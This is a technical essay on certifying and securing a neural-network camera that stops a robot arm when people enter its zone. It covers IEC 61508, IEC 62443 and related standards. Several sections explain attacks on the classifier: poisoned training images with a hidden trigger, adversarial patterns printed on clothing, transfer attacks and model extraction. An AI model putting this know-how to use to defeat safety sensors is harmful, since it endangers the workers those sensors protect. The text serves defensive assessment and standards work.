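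According to publications cited in the paper, neural networks and conventional image processing both miss at least 2% of obstacles. The paper's worked example assumes a 4% miss rate and two obstacles or episodes of degraded images a day. The paper concludes that a single learned channel cannot meet the target, so it combines two channels into a module. One channel uses a neural network and the other preferably uses conventional image processing without AI. A voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, uses the shorter distance if the channels differ, and signals an error if they disagree for long. In the largest version, three such modules work in parallel and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track.

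| Arrangement | Probability of missing an obstacle | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | $3.3 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| One module of two channels | $0.04^2 = 0.0016$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Three modules | $0.0016^3 = 4.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Tolerable | $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-7}$ |

For one module, the paper prints $6 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, but its own formula gives the value in the table. Both are far too high. With three modules, the rate is nearly 300 times lower than the target, provided that all six channels fail independently. If all six miss the same obstacle more than about once in 830,000 encounters, these shared misses alone push the system above the tolerable rate. This means that at most about one in 33,000 of a single channel's misses can be shared by all six. In the digit experiments, about half the misses were common to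 both networks. Conventional image processing probably differs more from a network than a second network does, but the required independence is still extreme.

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the channels being independent, and they propose a test for this. For each test image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. The researchers don't report running this test. Even a favourable result wouldn't establish independence, because two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a grey object in deep shade. Fog and snow affect all the cameras at once. In these conditions, the design relies on at least one channel detecting that its images have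 no discernible shapes, after which the train makes an emergency stop.

They also propose a test for kinds of obstacle that the network never detects. Testers sort the images the network recognises into classes whose members it treats alike, then draw random test images until every class has appeared. They then assume that an undetected kind makes up some small fraction of the images, and keep drawing until it would almost certainly have appeared too. If that fraction is one in 10,000, the earlier formula for failure-free tests gives about 30,000 images at 95% confidence. The method can find only the kinds of obstacle that are in the image collection.

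EN 50129, a European railway standard for safety-related electronics, accepts redundancy as a safeguard only against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore conclude that their detector cannot be certified under the current European railway standards alone. They turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that allows for residual errors from machine learning.

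### Supervising functions in ISO/IEC TR 5469

A supervising function, also called a safety cage, is a conventional, separately assured function that keeps a classifier's effects within safe limits. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* relates safety monitors to the hardware and system requirements in section 7.4 of IEC 61508-2. It treats these monitors as assurance for the whole system, but treats redundant learned components only as a way to make one component's output more reliable.

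Clause 10 of TR 5469 covers detection mechanisms for switching, supervision with constraints, and redundancy with diversity. Nemko, a testing organisation, summarises them as backup systems, supervisory controls and redundant voting.

Switching requires a monitor, a backup and a switch. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) describes this pattern for telecommunications. An AI system controls the network while a trusted monitor watches for violations of critical properties. If the monitor detects a violation, the switch hands control to a simpler, trusted backup until the AI system has recovered. The backup may perform less well than the AI system but has to meet the highest standards. In the robot cell, the backup could be a conventional controller that moves the arm so slowly that it can't hurt anyone.

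Supervision with constraints doesn't depend on detecting that the AI has failed. Every output passes through a limiter, for instance

$$v_{\text{arm}} = \min(v_{\text{AI}},\, v_{\max}),$$

so the arm never exceeds $v_{\max}$ whatever speed a learned planner requests. Doran and Reif mention a similar use in process control, where a network estimates the reading of an unreliable sensor. Conventional rules bound the estimate and discard it if it breaks them.

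A monitor can also work without a backup if the equipment has a safe state, since it can stop the arm. This is useful when the image is frozen or too dark.

These patterns move the strict requirements to the conventional parts. According to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), the monitor and the backup must meet the assurance level of the whole arrangement. In current aviation practice, if that is level A, the most demanding level, the complex function they protect may need only level C. But this practice concerns conventional software. With a learned function, someone must also define the input regions in which the monitor should switch to the backup, and that definition may come from the less rigorous level C development.

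The constraint pattern also works better for networks that control something than for networks that recognise something. A limiter can reject a speed of five metres per second because no safe arm moves that fast. Both of the camera's labels, however, are permissible outputs. If a sharp, well-lit image with a person in it is labelled "clear", no simple rule can catch the error, because catching it requires detecting people.

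The supervisor's position matters too. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) argues that when a controller is adaptive, like the network NASA used in an F-15 to help pilots control a damaged aircraft, any safety function has to sit between the learned controller and the actuators. He also argues that TR 5469 doesn't fit such controllers well, because it describes AI as a model that conventional software consults. For the camera, the supervisor should act directly on the arm's power and have its own sensor, since a supervisor that reads the classifier's label will miss whatever the classifier misses.

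A supervising function must also remain switched on. In March 2018, an experimental Uber vehicle killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Ladkin, the vehicle sensed her, but its classification of her kept changing during the last five seconds before the collision. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted an automatic braking system, but it was disabled in favour of Uber's own, which braked only a fraction of a second before impact. Ladkin doesn't claim that Volvo's system would have saved her if it had been enabled.

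### A second classifier that works on frequencies

Doran uses the word "cage" differently, for a second image classifier run alongside the first. Image classifiers normally work on amplitudes, the brightness of each pixel. A picture can also be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine textures, and tools that check whether a digital image is authentic often use the frequencies of these patterns. Doran sees little reason not to run one classifier on the amplitudes and another on the frequencies, with the second acting as a sort of cage for the first.

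Doran's suggestion is plausible against slight manipulations of the input, which were his concern, because one network may detect a pattern designed to fool the other. However, an attacker may also be able to fool several models at once. The idea is weaker against ordinary misses, because converting the input to frequencies neither adds nor removes information, so a person hidden behind a panel is hidden in both versions. Doran reports no test of the idea. Since the second network also learns from data, it is a redundant classifier and needs the same evidence of independence as any other. It would not take over the SIL as a conventional supervising function could.

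### A light curtain around the danger zone

A light curtain is a row of light beams that triggers a stop when something interrupts one of them. It is a conventional device with a trigger as simple as the blade cover's. Suppose the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop from full speed and 0.1 seconds from a reduced speed, and the curtain reacts in 0.02 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers

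$$1.6 \times (0.02 + 0.4) \approx 0.67 \text{ m}$$

before the arm stops from full speed, but only 0.19 metres if it was already moving slowly. (A real installation needs an additional allowance for hands that reach through the beams.) The factory could combine the curtain with the camera in several ways.

| Arrangement | If the classifier misses a person | What has to meet the SIL |
|---|---|---|
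| Curtain 0.67 m from the arm's reach; the camera slows the arm when someone approaches | The curtain stops the arm in time | The curtain |
| Curtain 0.2 m from the arm's reach, because the camera should already have slowed the arm | The curtain may stop the arm too late | The curtain and the classifier |
| The camera suppresses the curtain's stop when it sees only a workpiece pass | The curtain does nothing | The classifier as well |

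The SIL applies to the supervisor alone only in the first arrangement. There, the curtain detects the hazardous event with its own beams and can reach the safe state in time whatever the arm is doing, and the classifier cannot mute, delay or reconfigure it. The hazard analysis also has to assume that every entry reaches the curtain, with no credit for people the camera detects first. The classifier then belongs to usage level C, because it changes how often the curtain has to act. It may belong to level D if it does not affect this.

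*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI that predicts how leaked hydrogen will spread and shows the forecast to operators, while an independent emergency shutdown system runs on conventional safety logic. The paper assigns the AI to level D. Level C might be more cautious, because an operator who trusts a wrong forecast could make a shutdown necessary, but the shutdown itself doesn't depend on the forecast.

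In the first arrangement, the classifier adds no safety that the factory can claim, since the curtain would meet the requirement without it. It makes production smoother, because a slow arm needs fewer abrupt stops. Factories want such cameras largely because they can do things a curtain cannot. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) write in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* that conventional measures often restrict autonomous machines too much. A curtain stops the arm for a pallet as well as for a person. A classifier could avoid stopping for the pallet, but that is the third arrangement, in which a missed detection can injure someone. A supervising function therefore solves the SIL problem where a conventional device can already recognise the danger, but helps much less where only the classifier can.

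### Certified products and prototypes

Several products from 2025 and 2026 combine learned person detection with a safety claim, but the claims differ in what they cover. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) describes the product closest to the danger-zone camera, a camera sensor that uses AI to detect people in a critical zone and stops the machine within milliseconds. The company says the sensor has a SIL 1 certificate under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508, and that no camera sensor of this kind had a certificate before. These are the manufacturer's own claims, and SIL 1 is one level below what the danger-zone camera needs. A buyer would also have to check whether the certificate covers the recognition of people or only the hardware and conventional software around the network, and for which mode of operation, clothing and lighting it holds.

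A certificate can also cover detection performance without assigning a SIL. MarineLink's *Zelim's ZOE Man-Overboard Detection System Becomes First Fully Certified Solution* (2026) reports that the classification body Lloyd's Register certified a learned system that detects people who fall from ships. Over 90 days on a cruise ship under way, the system detected 97% of simulated falls, more than ISO 21195 requires. A 3% miss rate would lie in the SIL 1 band for low-demand mode, but ISO 21195 sets a minimum detection performance, and the certificate does not cover systematic capability or hardware failures.

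Other manufacturers keep the learned part out of the safety function. ifm (2026) sells a camera for construction and farm machines that recognises people up to 30 metres away and warns the operator. The company calls the camera "an additional layer of protection" and announces no SIL. LUIS advertises the "first safety AI camera on the market" for vehicles, but it uses "functionally safe" to describe the communication between camera and vehicle, which is a much narrower claim than safe recognition.

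In Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, two German research institutes are building a prototype camera system that detects people around robots and is meant to surpass light barriers. One obstacle to certification is the shortage of accepted evidence. TÜV SÜD, a German testing organisation, says that only a few established procedures produce AI test results that an assessor can use. It is working with the company QuantPi, whose platform tests a model from outside and reports its performance with confidence limits. This could standardise how suppliers report a miss rate, but the confidence limits still depend on the number of independent trials.

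Certified sensors that could act as supervisors are also improving. Sonair's *Robotersicherheit wird dreidimensional* (2026) announces an ultrasonic sensor for robots, certified up to SIL 2. It covers a three-dimensional space, not just a single plane like a laser scanner, and Sonair presents it as a check, independent of cameras and AI, that the space around the robot is safe. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* describes a camera from the sensor maker Sick that measures distance by the travel time of light. The camera is rated performance level c under the machinery standard ISO 13849, which corresponds roughly to SIL 1. The ultrasonic sensor could replace the light curtain at the danger zone in the first arrangement and also detect people who approach above or below a scanner's plane.

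## Which requirements of IEC 62443 a classifier can meet

The supplier of the danger-zone camera will find IEC 62443 easier to satisfy than IEC 61508. Its requirements rarely depend on a definition of a person, because they treat the neural network mainly as a file to protect, with an origin, a version and a list of people who may change it. The difficulties come from attacks that don't touch that file, such as tampering with the training images, altering what the camera sees, or copying the network by observing its responses.

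### The development practices of Part 4-1

The requirements of Part 4-1 generally begin with "A process shall be employed", according to *EN IEC 62443-4-1:2018/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment from CENELEC, the European electrical standards body. A company can employ such a process for training runs as well as for programming. The draft adds a ninth practice, security risk management, to the existing eight. The table shows how far the practices suit the camera's network.

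| Practice | What carries over | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Security management | Protected training computers, file checks, guarded signing keys | Whether purchased images count as a supplied component |
| Risk management and security requirements | A threat model of the whole route from photograph to stop signal | How likely an attack on the network is to succeed |
| Secure design | Layers of defence, such as a light curtain beside the camera | How to build layers into the network itself |
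| Secure implementation | Coding rules and reviews for the ordinary program | An equivalent for the weights |
| Verification and validation testing | Penetration tests of the camera's interfaces | A pass criterion for manipulated images |
| Security-related issues | Receiving, assessing and disclosing reports | Which misses count as vulnerabilities |
| Update management | Testing, documenting and delivering new versions | Whether retraining is a security update |
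| Security guidelines | Instructions on accounts, operation and disposal | Limits on what may appear in front of the lens |

Threat modelling is a structured search for ways to attack a product, and the draft describes it as a key concept throughout. The team draws trust boundaries, which mark where data arrives from a less trusted source. For the camera, these run between the photographers and the supplier's server, between the update server and the camera, and between the scene and the lens. The method allows all three, but a team used to ordinary software might overlook the last. Joint guidance by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with partners in five other countries, therefore advises operators to add adversarial inputs and data poisoning to their threat models. It also recommends MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems.

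The supplier can also control access to the training pipeline the same way software companies control access to source code. It gives different people the rights to add images, change labels, start a training run and release the result, so that no single employee can relabel images and approve the network trained on them. Reviewing changes is harder than it is for code, because nobody can check 10,000 new photographs as carefully as a colleague can check ten changed lines.

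Part 4-1 leaves the supplier to decide which of a classifier's misses to handle as security issues. Suppose a customer reports that the camera misses anyone in a certain striped vest. With no attacker involved, this looks like an ordinary miss, but anyone who hears about it can wear the vest to avoid detection. A sensible rule would be to treat every miss that people can cause on purpose as a vulnerability. The remedy is usually retraining, which produces a new weights file but changes no code, whereas CENELEC describes security updates as "code changes" in the Part 4-1 draft. Most assessors would probably accept the new weights as an update anyway.

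### The network as a file under Part 4-2

Suppose the supplier releases version 8 of the network and signs the weights file. A technician logs in under her own name, and the camera checks whether her role allows her to load a network. The camera then verifies the signature, installs the file and logs the time, the user, the version and the result. If version 8 causes trouble, she restores version 7 from a backup. Part 4-2 has requirements for access rights, authentic updates, logging and recovery, which would apply equally to a file of conveyor speeds. At SL 4, Part 4-2 also requires support for approval by a second person when an action could seriously affect the process.

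These requirements would have stopped the technician who loaded a better network without telling anyone, unless the supplier had also signed that network for another product. The signature should therefore cover more than the weights. A network trained on images of one size or brightness may work badly if the program that supplies its images scales them differently, and a stop threshold chosen for version 7 may be wrong for version 8. If the supplier signs the weights, scaling, threshold and camera type as one package, nobody can load an untested combination of genuine parts. The camera also needs a rule about old versions, since an attacker who knows a weakness in version 7 might try to restore that version.

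Finding out why the camera missed someone takes more than logs of logins and updates. CISA and its partners advise operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components as well. At one byte per pixel and ten images a second, the camera produces about 265 GB a day, which is too much to keep for long. Saving only the two seconds around each entry, at ten entries an hour, would reduce this to about 1.5 GB a day. Another sensor has to trigger the recording, because if the classifier triggered it, the log would omit the people the classifier missed.

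### Poisoned training data

The zones and conduits of IEC 62443 divide up a plant, but someone may have tampered with the training images for the camera's network on a contractor's laptop before the camera arrived there. Crude poisoning makes the network worse overall, which validation will probably reveal, but a more careful attacker gives it a hidden weakness.

Suppose the supplier buys 100,000 labelled images, and an attacker has slipped in 200 pictures of people with a yellow triangle on the shoulder, all labelled "clear". If the attack works, the network learns that a yellow triangle means an empty zone. Nobody in the test images wears a triangle, so the measured miss rate doesn't change. Nobody entering the zone in the factory wears one either until the attacker puts a triangle sticker on someone's jacket, and the network can then miss that person.

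The supplier could check some of the labels by hand. If $k$ of $N$ images are poisoned and a reviewer checks $m$ at random, the probability of overlooking all of them is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^m.$$

If 1,000 images are checked, the chance that none of them is poisoned is 14% when the dataset contains 200 poisoned images and 82% when it contains 20. Whether 20 are enough for the attacker depends on the network. The supplier can investigate this by poisoning a copy of the data. A reviewer who finds a poisoned image may mistake it for an accidental labelling error. If 1% of the labels are wrong by accident, the sample contains about ten accidental errors and, with 200 poisoned images in the dataset, about two malicious ones.

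The closest requirement in Part 4-1 concerns externally provided components. It covers a network that the supplier buys ready-trained, because the network becomes part of the camera. It less clearly covers the training photographs, which stay on the supplier's server. CENELEC's draft defines a component as hardware or software that makes up part of a product, and a third-party component as one "included in a product". On a literal reading, a supplier could check every purchased software library but ignore the origin of the images that determine what the network does.

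Closing this gap would take a requirement to treat training data as a supplied component, with a known source, a version and someone responsible for it. In a blog post on machine vision, ISAGCA similarly recommends computing a hash (a digital fingerprint) of every image set as soon as it leaves production, keeping the raw images on write-once storage, and logging which camera produced them. This makes later changes visible but doesn't help with images that were already poisoned when the hash was computed.

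ISA's position paper *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation* lists "real-world data poisoning" as a separate attack. Here the attacker could stage the scene in front of the camera instead of altering the image files. If the supplier retrains the classifier on images from customers' factories, a worker can influence the next version by what he does on camera, and every image will still have a valid signature.

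Retraining on customers' images also reverses the direction of supply that IEC 62443 assumes. Products pass from supplier to integrator to asset owner, but these images go from the asset owner back to the supplier. Part 4-1 applies to developers and maintainers and explicitly excludes integrators and users, so it places no duty on the factory that provides the images. The supplier would have to write such duties into a contract. The factory also has reason to want a contract, since the government guidance advises operators to negotiate how vendors may use their data.

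### Altered images that pass input validation

An adversarial example works because a classifier adds up small contributions from a great many pixels. Let $D = z_{\text{clear}} - z_{\text{person}}$ be the difference between the two raw scores, and let $g_i$ be the amount by which $D$ changes when pixel $i$ gets one step brighter. If someone changes each pixel by a small amount $\delta_i$, then approximately

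$$\Delta D \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

An attacker who may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ steps brightens those with a positive $g_i$ and darkens the others. Every term then has the same sign, and the total is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If all the $g_i$ have the same magnitude, the noise's typical effect is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pixels, which is about 554 for the camera's 307,200.

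Here is an example with invented numbers. The network sees a person, with $D = -3$, so the score for "clear" is about 5%. Each pixel can shift $D$ by 0.00001 per brightness step. An attacker who changes every pixel by two steps out of 255 shifts $D$ by

$$307{,}200 \times 0.00001 \times 2 \approx 6.1.$$

The score for "clear" rises to about 96%, above the 95% threshold for letting the arm move. Random noise of the same strength would shift $D$ by only about 0.01, too little to change the decision. This explains why a network can cope with noisy images in validation and still fail against an attacker. A deep network is not exactly linear, so the calculation is only a guide for small changes.

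Input validation is the requirement in Part 4-2 that comes closest to addressing this attack, but the altered image passes its checks. The requirements for communication integrity and software protection help more, because an attacker has to get between the image sensor and the classifier to change individual pixels, and these requirements are meant to prevent that. IEC 62443 protects fairly well against the digital version of this attack.

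ISAGCA also suggests a small program in front of the network that randomly compresses, crops or slightly blurs each image. It says research shows that this greatly reduces the success of attacks calculated from a network's gradients (the $g_i$ above) while maintaining accuracy. This is plausible, since blurring averages out changes to single pixels. But an attacker who knows about the program can look for alterations that survive most crops and blurs. Randomness also complicates the safety assessment, because the same image could get different labels on two occasions, and two redundant computers would have to use the same random numbers for their results to be comparable.

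### Attacks through the lens

An attacker can also change the scene, for example with a printed pattern on a jacket. The pattern covers fewer pixels but can change each one much more. In the invented example, 6,000 pixels, or about 2% of the image, would have to change by about 100 steps each to push the score for "clear" just above 95%, though the approximation is rough for changes this large. This attack is harder than the digital one because a real pattern also has to work from different distances and angles and after the printer has altered its colours. But it requires no login, no network connection and no access to the camera's housing.

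A conduit connects zones of equipment, so light from the scene is not a conduit. The lens may count as an external interface, which the draft amendment to Part 4-2, CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), defines as a physical or logical interface that someone can access from outside. Authenticating users, the usual protection for such an interface, would make no sense here because the camera has to stop the arm for everyone, including burglars and visitors without badges. The draft includes a warning that authentication must not prevent local emergency actions.

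The draft's "supporting measures" fit better. These are functions or procedures in the product's surroundings, including physical protection, that help meet a requirement. The supplier could state that the camera is suitable only for halls with controlled entry where workers wear plain overalls. This makes the factory responsible for meeting those conditions, but the assumption is at least explicit, so an assessor can ask whether it is realistic. A second sensor that does not use images would provide stronger protection, since a jacket with a pattern designed to fool a camera still interrupts a light beam.

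People without specialist skills can also defeat the camera. A worker who is tired of production stops may notice that the arm keeps moving when he carries a large sheet of cardboard, and his colleagues may copy him. He does not want to hurt anyone, and his means and skills put him at the bottom of the security level scale, but the safety function fails just as it would if an expert had attacked it. A test that used only mathematically optimised patterns would miss this weakness.

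### Attacks that carry over to another network

The calculation above assumes that the attacker knows every $g_i$, which requires the weights. If the supplier encrypts them, the attacker can train a substitute network on similar images, calculate the alteration for it and try it on the camera. This works to the extent that the two networks respond to the same pixels in the same direction. Let $s$ be the share of pixels for which the signs agree. With equally large contributions, the shift in the camera's network is

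$$\Delta D \approx (2s - 1)\,\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

If the networks have nothing in common, $s$ is one half and the attack is no better than noise. But if the attacker changes each pixel by ten steps instead of two, agreement on only 60% of the pixels is enough to shift $D$ by 6.1, as much as the original attack with full knowledge. Ten steps are about 4% of the brightness range, which a person might notice on a plain wall but probably not on patterned clothing.

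Confidentiality therefore protects a classifier less than it protects a password. A roughly similar network may give an attacker most of what he needs, but he cannot log in with only most of a password's characters. Redundancy may also help less against an attacker. Two networks that share only half their ordinary misses may share far more when an attacker searches for a pattern that fools both.

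Doran describes perturbation as a way to corrupt training, cause wrong classifications and steal models, but he gives no success rates, and the numbers here only illustrate the mechanism. The camera's supplier would have to measure the transfer directly. Its team could train several substitute networks without using the product's weights, print the patterns that work on them, and film people wearing these patterns with the camera. The team could then compare the share of entries the camera misses with the share it misses when the same people wear plain clothes.

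### Copying the network through its answers

Doran also describes model extraction, in which an attacker sends inputs to a network and treats the answers as equations for its weights. The method is easiest to see with a network that has only one layer. Its two scores then satisfy

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{clear}}}{p_{\text{person}}} = b + \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

A black image, with every $x_i = 0$, gives the offset $b$. An image with a single bright pixel gives that pixel's weight. If the camera accepts stored images and reports precise scores, the attacker needs 307,201 images, which take about eight and a half hours at ten a second. If it reveals only whether the arm would stop, each answer contains at most one bit, so reconstructing the same number of 16-bit values would take at least 4.9 million images, or almost six days at the same rate.

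Nobody can solve the equations of a deep network this easily, but the attacker can collect the camera's outputs for many images and train a copy on them. The copy will be imperfect, but it may be good enough to calculate patterns that also work against the camera.

Access control does not prevent this, since the attacker may be entitled to every answer. He can buy the same camera and show it pictures on a screen at home. Even in the factory, ten images a second is the camera's normal workload, so protection against overload would not be triggered. Limits on simultaneous sessions don't help either, because one session is enough. The closest requirements are those on confidentiality, which cover the stored weights, and on continuous monitoring, which could cover unusual images if someone defined what is unusual.

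The supplier could limit the camera's output to what the safety controller needs, which is the stop signal and not a score with five decimal places. Doran notes that developers can also perturb the training process to make a model harder to discover by probing. But the plant's engineers may want the scores to see whether the camera's confidence is falling, and the safety assessor would also have to understand the perturbed training process.

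A related attack, model inversion, uses a network to reveal its training data. For the camera, this data could be pictures of identifiable workers. The confidentiality requirements protect such pictures on a disk or in transit, but a supplier could delete them all and still deliver traces of them in the network's weights.

An attacker who copies a network can try attacks on the copy in private as often as he likes, and may then need only one attempt in the factory. Copying therefore matters for safety, even though it injures nobody by itself and is mainly a loss of intellectual property for the supplier.

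### What ISA, government agencies and critics recommend

ISA's position paper calls ISA/IEC 62443 a "flexible and comprehensive framework" for current and future vulnerabilities in industrial control systems, but does not explain how any part of it applies to a trained network. The paper expresses much less confidence about AI, describing "genuinely new forms of attack" and a technology with "no well-established assurance regime and a lack of clear standards".

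The accompanying texts make a stronger claim. When ISA (2025) announced the paper, it credited frameworks like ISA/IEC 62443 with a key role in making AI systems transparent, secure and reliable. ISAGCA's *ISA's New Position Paper Offers Stance on Industrial AI* presents the series as a foundation for securing AI-enabled control systems and calls for controls against adversarial manipulation from the start. ISA is the primary developer of the series, so its confidence is unsurprising. The series does offer a foundation for securing the camera, but the controls against manipulated images would have to come from elsewhere.

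The guidance by CISA and its partners is more cautious, warning that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that systems such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It is written for plant operators, whereas Parts 4-1 and 4-2 are for suppliers. Some of its advice does not suit the camera, because an operator cannot confirm each decision when the arm has to stop within half a second. The advice to fall back to conventional automation is easier to follow. For instance, the arm can run slowly behind a light curtain whenever the camera's performance falls below a limit.

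The agencies also complain of a lack of AI standards for industrial equipment, since the existing ones mostly suit office and data-centre systems. They do point to documents from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, including baseline security requirements for AI models (TS 104 223) and a report on the security of data supply chains (TR 104 048). These separate documents reflect the view that machine learning needs its own controls. For now, the camera's supplier would have to combine an industrial standard that does not address learned behaviour with AI requirements written mainly for non-industrial systems.

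Thermos (2026) comes closest to criticizing the series in *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?*, although he too calls it a practical and effective foundation. Thermos, who works for the security company Palindrome Technologies, argues that a system can satisfy important security controls and still give unsafe recommendations. He therefore asks for four kinds of evidence, shown here with examples for the camera.

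| Evidence | Example for the camera |
|---|---|
| Architecture and controls | A map of every route by which images and weights reach the camera |
| Behaviour in operation | The miss rate in this factory's light and clothing |
| Adversarial testing | Entries by people in printed patterns, and training runs with poisoned images |
| Assurance after installation | A check for new kinds of miss after someone rearranges the hall |

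IEC 62443 covers the architecture well, but the miss rate is primarily a safety question. Adversarial testing could fit under the vulnerability and penetration tests that Part 4-1 already requires, if the supplier's threat model includes the scene and the training data.

All these sources accept conventional security controls as a base and recommend additional measures for AI, but they don't establish whether a buyer can rely on a certificate to cover the additional work. Doran is less concerned about the development process and expects security measures from model-based design to work for neural networks too, except for data manipulation. That exception is large because poisoning, printed patterns and extraction all depend on data. ISA, the agencies and Thermos give no success rates for these attacks, so they offer little help in deciding how much additional testing is enough.

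### The 2026 drafts of Parts 4-1 and 4-2

No requirement in the draft amendments is named after machine learning or AI, and neither term is among the definitions and abbreviations they add. The omission matters little where the wording is general. For example, a requirement to protect "software and information" includes a weights file. It matters more where the definitions are narrow, as they are for components and code changes.

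The drafts have room for the missing tests. CENELEC's Part 4-2 draft introduces security test modules, each with an aim, a method and acceptance criteria, and requires products to pass every applicable module. It also distinguishes between tests with and without login credentials. A module for classifiers could similarly distinguish between testers who have the weights and testers who see only the camera's reaction. It could also allow more attempts and more tools at higher security levels, which would link the tests to the attacker's resources.

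The acceptance criterion would be difficult to set. By the earlier formula, 299 entries without a miss support a miss rate below 1%, but only for people wearing the patterns the testers tried. An attacker looks for other patterns, so a supplier could pass such a module honestly and still have a camera that a better pattern defeats. The result should be reported as the effort the testers made, which is roughly what a security level expresses.

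CENELEC's consultation on the drafts of Parts 4-1 and 4-2 ended on 5 June 2026, and their catalogue entries give August 2027 as the publication date. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal under the Cyber Resilience Act, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. If the texts stay as they are, the camera could gain that presumption without being tested on a person wearing a printed pattern, unless the supplier's own threat model calls for that test.

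## Where the safety and security framings diverge

A visitor's coat can accidentally cause the network to miss a person, and an intruder can deliberately cause the same dangerous failure with a printed pattern. The factory's safety and security engineers would assess the two events differently, and they would give opposite advice on some decisions about the camera.

### Chance and intent

The camera's overall miss rate is the average of the miss rates $p_k$ for each type of entry, weighted by that type's share of normal entries. An attacker chooses the type, so the relevant miss rate for security is the highest one the attacker can produce, $\max_k p_k$, however rare that type is among normal entries.

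Suppose the network always misses one type of entry that occurs once in ten million. At ten entries an hour, this causes $10^{-6}$ dangerous misses per hour, which is the SIL 2 limit. Ordinary testing would almost certainly not reveal it. Suppose also that an attacker has a copy of the network that processes 1,000 images a second, and a program that generates images as varied as real entries. The attacker can expect to find the weakness in about 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours, and can then use it repeatedly. Using the network's gradients to calculate an image alteration that causes a miss would be faster still.

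BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025) lists 24 assumptions that cause trouble between the two disciplines, each with warning signs and a remedy. One is that systems behave deterministically except when components fail, and that engineers can model those failures from historical data. According to the guide, digital technology generally doesn't fail this way, especially when an adversary acts. The guide is based on the opinion of a panel of practitioners and contains no measurements, but the arithmetic supports it on this point.

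Attacks also undermine the assumption, often made in safety calculations, that failures are independent. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) examines layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the failure probabilities of separate protective layers. In a chemical plant, engineers keep the control and safety systems physically apart but often connect them by a data link. An attacker who takes over the control system can use that link to reach the safety system.

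The robot cell has the same structure if a link connects the arm's ordinary controller to its safety controller. Let $a$ be the probability that an attacker takes over the ordinary controller, $s$ the probability that he takes over the safety controller directly, and $b$ the probability that he gets across the link. If nobody attacks in the opposite direction, the formula by Tantawy and colleagues for losing both controllers reduces to

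$$P = a\,(s + b - sb).$$

With invented values of $a = 0.01$, $s = 0.001$ and $b = 0.2$, the result is about 0.002. Multiplying the separate probabilities of losing each controller gives 0.00003, which is 67 times too low.

Tantawy and colleagues would estimate such values from penetration tests and attack trees, which list the possible routes into a system. These estimates go out of date faster than failure rates, because a newly published tool can raise $b$ overnight. They also note that a Poisson process, the model behind the argument for giving a classifier's errors a rate, does not describe attacks accurately. The method is therefore more useful for finding a dangerous link than for producing a number for a SIL claim.

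### What counts as harm

If an attacker copies the camera's neural network, the security assessor records a breach of confidentiality, but the safety assessor records no failure because the arm still stops for people.

Safety and security requirements can also conflict over diagnostics. BSI advises designers to make systems more observable, but warns that test points can introduce vulnerabilities. A port on the camera that streams every image and score would help an accident investigator, but it would also help a thief who wants to copy the network. Access control resolves most of this conflict, provided the investigator can still use the port after an accident.

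### Updating a frozen system

According to BSI, the assurance of a safety system is valid only while the system stays the same, whereas software has to change to remain secure as people discover vulnerabilities and new attacks. BSI doubts that engineers can fully achieve a compromise in which they freeze the safety system and surround it with security measures that adapt, because keeping the system secure over time also restricts how they can design the safety system itself.

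The compromise works reasonably well for most of the camera's weaknesses. For example, the factory can update a firewall every week without changing the model's weights. The compromise fails for adversarial examples because that weakness is in the weights, and retraining changes the part that the safety assessor most wants to keep fixed.

### Stopping as a goal of the attacker

Standstill is the arm's safe state, so a false alarm counts as a safe failure. But an attacker can disrupt production with false alarms alone, for example by taping a life-size photograph of a person to a pallet. If the attacker triggers a stop every ten minutes and each restart takes two minutes, the factory loses a fifth of its production even though the safety function works as specified.

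Frequent stops can also become a safety problem. BSI lists spurious trips among the behaviours that lead people to improvise modifications, such as hanging a cloth in front of the camera or bypassing it. The stop itself can be hazardous, for instance if the arm drops a heavy workpiece. According to a note in IEC 61508, engineers should consider whether activating a safety function, even without cause, creates a new hazard.

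Security responses need scrutiny because, as BSI warns, a poorly considered one can push a control system outside its design conditions. Suppose a camera monitors the zone around a robot arm, and a security program detects strange traffic and cuts the camera off from the network. A safety controller that treats the lost signal as a stop command will stop the arm, but one that waits for an explicit stop signal will let it keep moving while the zone is unmonitored. IEC 62443 addresses part of this problem through its availability requirement and the warning about local emergency actions in CENELEC's draft.

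### The security clauses of IEC 61508

In *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, Ladkin lists the clauses of the second edition that mention security. There are only a few:

| Clause | Content |
|---|---|
| Part 1, 1.2 m) | The standard does not specify requirements for security policies or services |
| Part 1, 7.4.2.3 | Engineers must determine hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including malevolent or unauthorised action; if such action is foreseeable, they should analyse the security threats |
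| Part 1, 7.5.2.2 | If they have identified threats, they should analyse vulnerabilities in order to specify security requirements |
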